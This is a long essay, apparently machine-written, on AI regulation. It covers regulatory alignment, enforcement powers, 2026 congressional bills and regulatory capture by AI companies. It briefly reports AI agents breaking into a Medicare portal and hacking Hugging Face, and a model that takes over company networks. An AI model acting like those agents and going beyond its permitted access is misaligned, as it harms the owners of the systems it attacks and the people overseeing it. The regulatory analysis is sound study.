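*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four ways to regulate AI: public disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. The article, by 11 scholars, most of them at Stanford, is the full version of their 2023 policy brief. "Alignment" in the title refers to the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want. The paper argues that a rule can fail in a similar way, either because it doesn't reduce the harm that prompted it (regulatory mismatch) or because it serves one public aim at the expense of another (value conflict).

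Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots gave students the names of four viruses that could cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found the same four on Wikipedia, along with similar pointers on how to obtain them. They suggested that inspecting laboratories that make DNA to order might achieve more than restricting chatbots. The white paper also recommended that DNA companies screen their orders. But naming a virus is much easier than making a weapon from it, and a comparison with the chatbots of 2023 is little evidence about a later model that can guide someone through failed experiments. Mismatch is also a weaker objection in hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a company network for $168 and no library offers a similar ability.

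Conflicts between values are harder to avoid. An agency can't check whether a program treats racial groups equally without data on race, but privacy law discourages it from collecting such data. Of 25 federal agencies told to assess racial equity, 21 reported problems with data. Rules for frontier AI involve a similar choice, because keeping a model's weights private makes both misuse and outside research harder. A new agency would not remove these conflicts, though it might have to settle them openly.

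### The objection to a super-regulator

Guha and colleagues advised against a single agency for all of AI. They counted at least eight federal bodies that already regulate some use of it, including those responsible for housing, consumer credit, hiring, self-driving cars and stockbrokers. A single agency that took over their powers would lack their knowledge of fields such as housing and medicine. If they kept their powers, the new agency would have to coordinate with them, and companies could face two sets of rules for one product. It might also hire away the few AI experts those bodies have. Guha and colleagues quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought presidents were drawn to reorganising government even though it rarely worked.

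This is a good argument against moving all AI regulation into one place, but a much weaker one against a small agency for frontier models. Such an agency could test whether a model helps people build weapons or attack networks, and leave loans and hiring to the regulators that handle them now. Some overlap would remain. If a hospital's AI assistant ran on a frontier model, the new agency might order a change to the model that the medical regulator would then have to review. The two agencies could handle this by agreeing on who acts first.

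Guha and colleagues preferred to start with incident reporting, which regulators already use in aviation and medicine. Developers learn of new dangers before the government does, and reporting would shorten the delay without requiring many expert officials. But reports, like lawsuits, usually follow some harm, so they would come too late to prevent a pandemic.

They also repeated their call for supervised outside audits, with examples of what can go wrong without supervision. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have limited what the auditors examined. It also required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the result. Pymetrics, another hiring company, chose the questions its auditors would answer.

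Guha and colleagues' model for supervision is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Accounting firms that audit listed companies must register with it, follow its standards and let it inspect their work. In 2022 it reviewed more than 800 audits and expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of them. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better. Research has found that its inspections improve audit quality. An equivalent for AI would be a new institution, so Guha and colleagues were closer to the supporters of a new agency than their warning suggests.

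### One violation, from a letter to a ban

Whichever body supervises developers needs powers to make them comply. The white paper lists powers that range from asking questions to closing a business. The authority might need such powers if, for example, an employee reported that a developer worried about a rival's launch had skipped a test for hacking ability that the law required for every large update.

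1. The authority demands the test records. The developer sends results for an older version and says the update was too small to count.
2. Inspectors visit and read the internal logs, which show that the update was large and that nobody tested it.
3. The authority orders an outside audit. The auditors run the missing test, find that the model can now break into well-defended networks, and discover two more skipped tests.
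4. The authority publishes the violation and the company's name, as American and European financial regulators do in cases of insider trading. Banks that use the model start asking questions.
5. It fines the developer.
6. The developer skips the next test as well and ignores an order to withdraw the update. The authority bans the model from the market. It might also bar the responsible executive from the industry, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from running listed companies.
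7. If the law requires a licence, the authority revokes it, and the company can't release any frontier model.

Anderljung and colleagues reserved the harshest steps for extreme cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars in damage, while breaking mandatory standards and ignoring explicit instructions. They also mentioned more severe penalties, noting that some financial offences lead to prison. Severe powers can be useful even if officials rarely use them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that companies cooperate more readily with a regulator's mild requests when they know it can impose much harsher measures.

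The fine has to be large enough to matter. If skipping the test earned the developer an extra $300 million, and the authority catches one such violation in four, then a fine deters only if

fine × 0.25 > $300 million,

which means more than $1.2 billion. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is far too small for this purpose. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it. Europe therefore already has most of these powers, though no licence to revoke.

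The first three steps could easily take months, by which time the developer may have released a successor, so an authority also needs an emergency power to stop a model while it investigates. Publicity and market bans work through customers and would not have affected the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so an authority would also need power over a company's own use of its models.

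### Staff and political abuse

Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise would enforce little. Even established departments were short of expertise in 2023. Guha and colleagues cited a Justice Department programme on AI and civil rights that listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff.

A regulator for frontier models alone would need fewer people than this suggests. If six companies each released six models a year, and a team of ten took four weeks to examine each one, the 36 examinations would take 144 team-weeks, which three teams, or 30 testers, could complete in a year. The authority would also need lawyers, inspectors and security staff, but the total would be in the hundreds at most. It would probably have more trouble recruiting 30 excellent testers at government salaries than funding their positions.

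An administration could also abuse its power over releases. It could delay a model because the president dislikes its answers or because the developer supports the other party. It could also approve a dangerous model from a friendly company, which outsiders would find harder to notice. The usual protection is an independent commission whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, who had that protection, so a statute may not stop a president from removing commissioners.

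The Constitution may require a licensing law to include precise definitions, deadlines and court review. These limits would also help prevent abuse, but each makes it harder for officials to stop a model when the evidence is uncertain, as it often is for a new capability. A sensible compromise is to let officials act quickly on limited evidence, but only for a few weeks, after which they must persuade a judge that the restriction should continue.

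### Supervising countries

A national agency has no authority over developers abroad, so some of the 2023 proposals were international. Six days after Altman's Senate testimony, he and two OpenAI colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. This agency would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

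Like other nuclear comparisons, the one with the IAEA suits computing power better than model weights. The IAEA also can't punish anyone, though it can report violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency set up the same way could do little against either of these two leading AI powers.

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed to certify countries rather than companies. Robert Trager had also co-written the white paper. The scheme has three parts:

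- An international organisation sets minimum standards for how countries regulate civilian AI.
- It checks each country's laws and enforcement, and certifies those that meet the standards.
- Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them specialised chips.

The organisation would not need to inspect every laboratory, and governments would not have to open military projects to foreigners. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar when it judges whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

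However, a model inside a product is harder to identify than an aircraft at an airport. The House chairs who investigated Chinese models in 2026 found that an American company may not know it is using one. The scheme also depends on which countries join. Exclusion from the American and European markets would matter a great deal to a small country. The threat would work much less well on China than on its imitators, because China has a large market of its own and makes most of the best open-weight models.

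### Congress and the question of who tests

In 2026 the American debate moved from whether to supervise frontier developers to who should test their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

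By September three senators were negotiating their own bill: the majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

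A duty of care adapts to new dangers better than a list of required tests, but it leaves a developer unsure what is enough until an official or a judge decides. The choice of tester therefore matters, and the senators disagreed about it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Klobuchar insisted that government experts help test and verify models. The talks had stopped by 29 September, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Blumenthal and Hawley were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

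Anthropic also circulated a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Such a narrow test would make political abuse difficult, but a model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years might not pose an "imminent" risk on the day of its release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the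 draft.

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
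| Senate talks | In dispute | Government could block certain unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Government could block a model only for an imminent disaster | Some overridden |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Stronger ones stay |
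| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government sets standards and could block models that are too dangerous | Stronger ones stay |

All three later proposals would put a new regulator inside the Department of Commerce. This compromise between the two positions of 2023 would concentrate expertise without taking housing or medicine away from the agencies with experience in them, but the regulator would not be independent, since the commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, covering models that a company uses only internally and letting officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, Hashim and colleagues note, but the secretary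 could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. Private testers are easier to hire in large numbers, but they have a reason to please the developers who pay them. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the results, which only partly removes that incentive.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests a remedy. Factories there had to pay for their own pollution audits. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators,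 but a regulator could still assign them and collect the fees itself.

### Voluntary auditors and the Illinois law

While Congress argued, the White House relied on promises from AI companies. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the arrangement as self-regulation. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

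Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked the Senate to go further than the accord did. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition called for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to adopt stricter rules. It did not specify which agency should be in charge.

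Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law fits the recommendation by Guha and colleagues better than any federal measure in force. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it can't replace testing before each release, because a company that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits.

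## Did industry co-authorship invite regulatory capture?

An agency that tests frontier models needs people who understand them, and many of those people work for the companies it would supervise. Some also helped write the white paper. Critics of the 2023 proposals therefore warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

### The theory and four separate charges

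The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. They tend to get their way because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group with little at stake. Suppose a rule lets five companies each charge 20 million customers an extra $2 a year. Each company gains $40 million a year and can easily pay for lobbyists, but hardly any customer would write to a senator to save $2 a year.

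In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues broadened the idea in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, defining capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and lobbying that leads to good laws. Under this definition, capture can occur when a company gets a rule weakened or blocked, as well as when it uses a strict rule against its rivals.

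Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans sent them customers. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the large AI companies are the bootleggers. The theory explains how capture could happen, but R Street gives no example of an AI rule that came about this way.

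Complaints about the 2023 proposals often ran together four charges:

- Companies wrote rules that suit them.
- The fixed costs of compliance would shut out smaller rivals.
- Companies set the agenda by choosing which risks count.
- Regulators would depend on the companies' expertise.

Barriers to small developers and industry influence over the rules are separate problems, and a proposal can have one without the other. A strict licence might shut out small developers even if consumer groups drafted all of it. A cheap reporting duty drafted by OpenAI's lawyers would not shut anyone out, but it might cover only the dangers that OpenAI was willing to discuss.

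### Who wrote the white paper

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations. Four listed OpenAI, including Gillian Hadfield, who was also a professor at the University of Toronto. Two were at Google DeepMind, one was at Microsoft, and one was at Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues also thanked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, among many others, for comments.

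No author listed an affiliation with Meta, whose business relied less on keeping models closed. None listed an affiliation with a consumer group, trade union or civil rights organisation either, although the paper proposed that consumer representatives help write the safety standards.

These facts show that companies had an opportunity to influence the paper, but not that they did so. The note on the first page says that authors need not agree with every claim and that their employers do not necessarily endorse the paper.

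An online critic thought that fines and public naming were hopelessly weak penalties for a technology that might kill everyone. One co-author replied that it had been hard to find common ground among people from universities, companies and non-profits. The group had looked for useful next steps that all of them could accept, the co-author said, and it was fair to call the result unambitious. This suggests a mild form of industry influence, since company employees in a group that works by consensus can weaken a text by withholding their agreement. But academics who thought licensing premature could have had the same effect.

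The paper gives some support to the charge that its proposed rules suited the companies. OpenAI already used outside experts to test its models, and had measured GPT-4's risks against what people could do without it. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors face the same costs. Limits on open release would also have burdened Meta more than OpenAI. But the paper rejected self-regulation as insufficient and discussed inspections, market bans and revocable licences, which would be unlikely choices for co-authors trying to protect their employers.

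The charge about fixed costs is weak because the paper's example threshold was a training run costing $100 million. Licences could still concentrate the market among a few developers, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. The charge about expertise is much stronger, and they raised it themselves, warning that rules informed by private-sector experts might be biased towards industry "to the detriment of society".

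### What AI policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation (six in the United States, three in the EU and one in Britain). They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The table shows the number of interviews in which participants identified each of the main channels of influence.

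| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions, for example by presenting AI as an arms race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers, or lend them computing power they cannot get elsewhere | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold important facts and publicise favourable examples | 9 |
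| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to candidates, or offer officials speaking invitations and other perks | 4 |

Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said AI companies were not trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, because several developers now have large revenues to protect.

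The high count for agenda-setting gives less support than it seems to for the complaint that companies used catastrophic risk to distract officials, because many of the examples were arguments against regulating at all, such as the claim that safety rules would hold back innovation. Other examples fit the complaint better, such as an AI ethics researcher's view that attention to text and image generators let surveillance and military uses go ignored.

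Interviews cannot prove that any of this changed a law, because they record what informed people believe about meetings that are mostly private. The counts show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, not how powerful it is, and the interviewers had shown people a list of channels beforehand, which may have prompted some answers. The researchers found interviewees through professional lists and referrals, so the sample was not random. Outcomes against the public interest are also hard to recognise when people disagree about what that interest is, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, and Wei and colleagues warned readers against concluding that it was.

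The evidence that companies lobby more than anyone else is firmer. Research that Wei and colleagues cite found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Companies' actions when a real law is at stake are a better test of their motives than their general statements about regulation. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials. Three OpenAI employees met the European Commission in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would treat all general-purpose systems as "high risk". In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways.

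The paper also proposed that officials drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its output could pass for human work. It included a request for exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting job descriptions. Its proposal to let developers make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new assessment had an obvious public benefit.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of requirements for foundation models, including risk assessment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The records do not show that OpenAI caused these changes, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar ones. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers'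 request and that the Act had since changed a lot.

Critics cite this lobbying as proof of hypocrisy, because Altman was touring the world calling for regulation when Perrigo revealed it. The dates weaken that accusation, since OpenAI sent its paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. But in May 2023, the month he testified, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. His position was not strictly inconsistent, because he wanted licences for much more powerful models than those of 2023. It was also convenient for OpenAI, since such licensing would not have covered any product it then sold.

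### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the intent of parts of the bill but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security and that federal policy would do more for innovation than a patchwork of state laws. He also warned that the bill would lead engineers to leave California.

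Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state enforcement and to a new state board, but not to what the bill would have required of developers.

The letter's case for federal rules was weak. Kwon mentioned bills in Congress "to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would back the US AI Safety Institute, another would give researchers access to AI resources, and the third would fund education, none of which requires anything of OpenAI.

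The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also wrote to Wiener, complaining of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". Google and Meta opposed the bill as well. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

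The companies disagreed again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, but OpenAI did not and had asked Newsom to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements as a substitute. By August 2026 OpenAI was calling on California to strengthen its law, but by then its agents had hacked Hugging Face and stricter rules had become more likely anyway. As the R Street Institute points out, a company may help write rules because it expects worse ones if it stays out.

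### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their leaders have since moved into elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million.

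Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, which opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The company spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every four and a half hours in the third quarter. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

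Outsiders cannot see all the money. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported Leading the Future's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. A tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed shows only $80.8 million for the network. A non-profit in the network that does not have to name its donors may explain part of the gap.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By June, groups favouring light regulation had spent $22 million in total, and groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million (Fortune, 2026).

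Neither network gained much from its spending in November. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, Stan reports, and most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

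The spending may have had influence even where it failed to win elections. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future's general election money went mostly to safe seats. Backing a certain winner cannot change the result, but it may make that member of Congress grateful. Legislators who saw millions of dollars spent to defeat Bores may also hesitate to write a similar law.

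The money also exposed a division inside OpenAI. Brockman withdrew his support for Leading the Future in the autumn and will not give all he had promised, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his withdrawal to pressure from the company's staff. It is therefore risky to infer the views of OpenAI's researchers, including those who co-wrote the white paper, from its executives' spending.

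### Self-interest, sincere concern or both

Knowing the companies' motives helps to predict which rules they will support and to judge how far to trust their advice. The table compares the main explanations with what the companies have done.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, by shutting out rivals | Leading companies keep supporting costly rules when a bill is about to pass | Fits the calls for licensing in 2023, but not the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 |
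| Self-interest, by keeping rules light | Companies welcome regulation in general and resist it for products they sell | Fits OpenAI's lobbying in Europe and California and the donations to Leading the Future, but not Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 |
| Sincere concern | Companies accept rules that cost them something | Fits Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold, but not OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 while it endorsed no binding alternative |
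| Both | Companies support rules against real dangers and try to make them convenient | Fits nearly everything, including Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let the government block a model only in very narrow circumstances |

The most common accusation in 2023 was that companies wanted regulation to shut out rivals, and that explanation has held up worst. Mixed motives fit best, but hardly any behaviour could refute that explanation. Choices that disadvantage a company are more informative. Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 operations to affect it more than most developers, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. OpenAI has made fewer such choices in its lobbying, although its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive.

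### Whether it matters who makes an argument

Defenders of the white paper can reply that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. This is correct for most of what Anderljung and colleagues claimed. Anyone could check that users had got past models' safeguards, or that LLaMA's weights had leaked within a week. The same standard applies to the paper's critics, so an investor's complaint about capture can be self-serving and still be right. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including those from Andreessen Horowitz, because they seem to serve the accuser's interests. They also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

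The reply fails where readers have to take a claim on trust, such as the paper's judgement that the systems of 2023 were not yet dangerous enough to license. Several authors worked for companies that made some of those systems and knew far more about them than outsiders did. Nothing since suggests that the judgement was wrong, but an independent tester would have been a better source for it.

Judging an argument only on its merits also misses what the argument leaves out. A sound case for controlling models that help to make biological weapons does not show that officials should spend their limited time on weapons instead of, say, biased hiring software. The paper also left details for others to settle, such as the pass mark for a safety test. Who settles them matters a good deal, because companies start with an advantage in writing standards.

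### The paper's remedies

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to hire more AI experts and to design institutions that can challenge private interests. In a footnote, they listed further precautions: involve many interest groups in writing rules, rely on independent experts, review the rules regularly, make former regulators wait before working for companies they supervised, and rotate staff between roles.

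Rotation looks practical even for a small agency. Three teams of testers could swap companies every year, so that none got too close to the people it examined. A waiting period is harder to impose, because good testers already give up a lot of pay to work for the government and might refuse the job if it limited where they could work next. It also does nothing about people who move from a company to the regulator. Enforcement may be weak too, since one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge conflicts of interest.

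Companies can gain influence over government by paying for its experts. Interviewees described industry-funded posts for technical staff in Congress. The former congressional staffer thought more technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That may be because the experts spot unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's outlook, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for government expertise, universities and auditors.

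Most of these precautions apply only once there is an agency to protect, after somebody has already framed the problem and drafted the options. The paper did ask governments to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before carrying out any of its proposals. An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone drafts a law may be the most important, because it largely determines what the draft will look like. The executive added that the most powerful companies could be more involved at that stage than others.

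## Present harms and the alternatives offered by civil society

Trade unions, human rights groups and many academics played little part in that early stage. In 2023 they told governments that people were already losing jobs, money and sometimes their liberty because of AI, and that talk of extreme risk made this easier to ignore. Their criticism combined three claims that need different evidence: extreme risks are not credible, attention to them crowds out other concerns, and rules for frontier models leave existing harms untouched. The critics also made their own proposals, some stricter than anything in the white paper.

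### The harms they described

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned that large language models string words together without regard to meaning and repeat the prejudices in their training data. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on that paper rejected the letter within days. Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

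In a reply on 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticised the letter for addressing none of the harm already being done. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, they said, while synthetic media spread and power became concentrated among a few people. They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for decisions its builders made. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media.

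Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* gave a longer list of harms, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Contractors did repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data to make chatbots seem well behaved. Hanna and Bender regarded warnings of extinction as hype, because a company that says its product could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is.

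On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the British prime minister. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with two digital rights groups, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. Their examples of present harm were a worker fired by an algorithm and a borrower unfairly profiled because of a postcode. They called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on remote risks. They also said that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

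A few critics attended, including Kak (2023), who told the ministers and executives in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* that a handful of companies risked entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions.

### Whether extreme risks are credible

Hanna and Bender denied that language models could reason, and compared them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. The comparison no longer holds, because GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every run. A bank with a similar network has reason to worry whether or not the model understands what it is doing.

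A better sceptical argument is that the research on existential risk from AI is weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for work on the subject and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would happen. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, which nobody knows how to test. Few considered who would own the systems or what infrastructure they would need.

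This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise probability of extinction, though a danger can be real even if many people have argued for it badly. The objection has less force against the white paper, because the severe risks it describes include a criminal using an obedient model to make a weapon, which doesn't require a conscious machine. Bareis and colleagues also ran their search in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

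A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a related complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replied with the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is right, but it justifies investigating a danger more easily than it justifies an expensive rule. If nobody can estimate the probability, multiplying it by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Testing a new model for weapons skills is cheap enough to justify on this principle, but a long ban on training would need much firmer evidence.

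### Whether one concern crowds out another

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that hypothetical risks distract from the regulation and enforcement needed now. The Bletchley agenda is the best evidence for this, since a two-day summit can fit only a limited number of sessions. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023.

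The EU's later actions fit the theory poorly. The AI Act it adopted in 2024 contains far more about uses such as hiring and policing than about the most capable models. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses but not its rules for general-purpose models, though there is no sign that it did so out of fear of extinction.

Seth Lazar, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wrote that whether attention to future risks crowds out attention to present harms is an empirical question. He also pointed out that researchers studying discrimination had themselves looked ahead when they showed that careless machine learning would produce biased decisions, and he credited their early warnings with limiting the damage. He did not measure how much the warnings helped, but the example shows that thinking ahead need not compete with concern for people whom AI is harming now.

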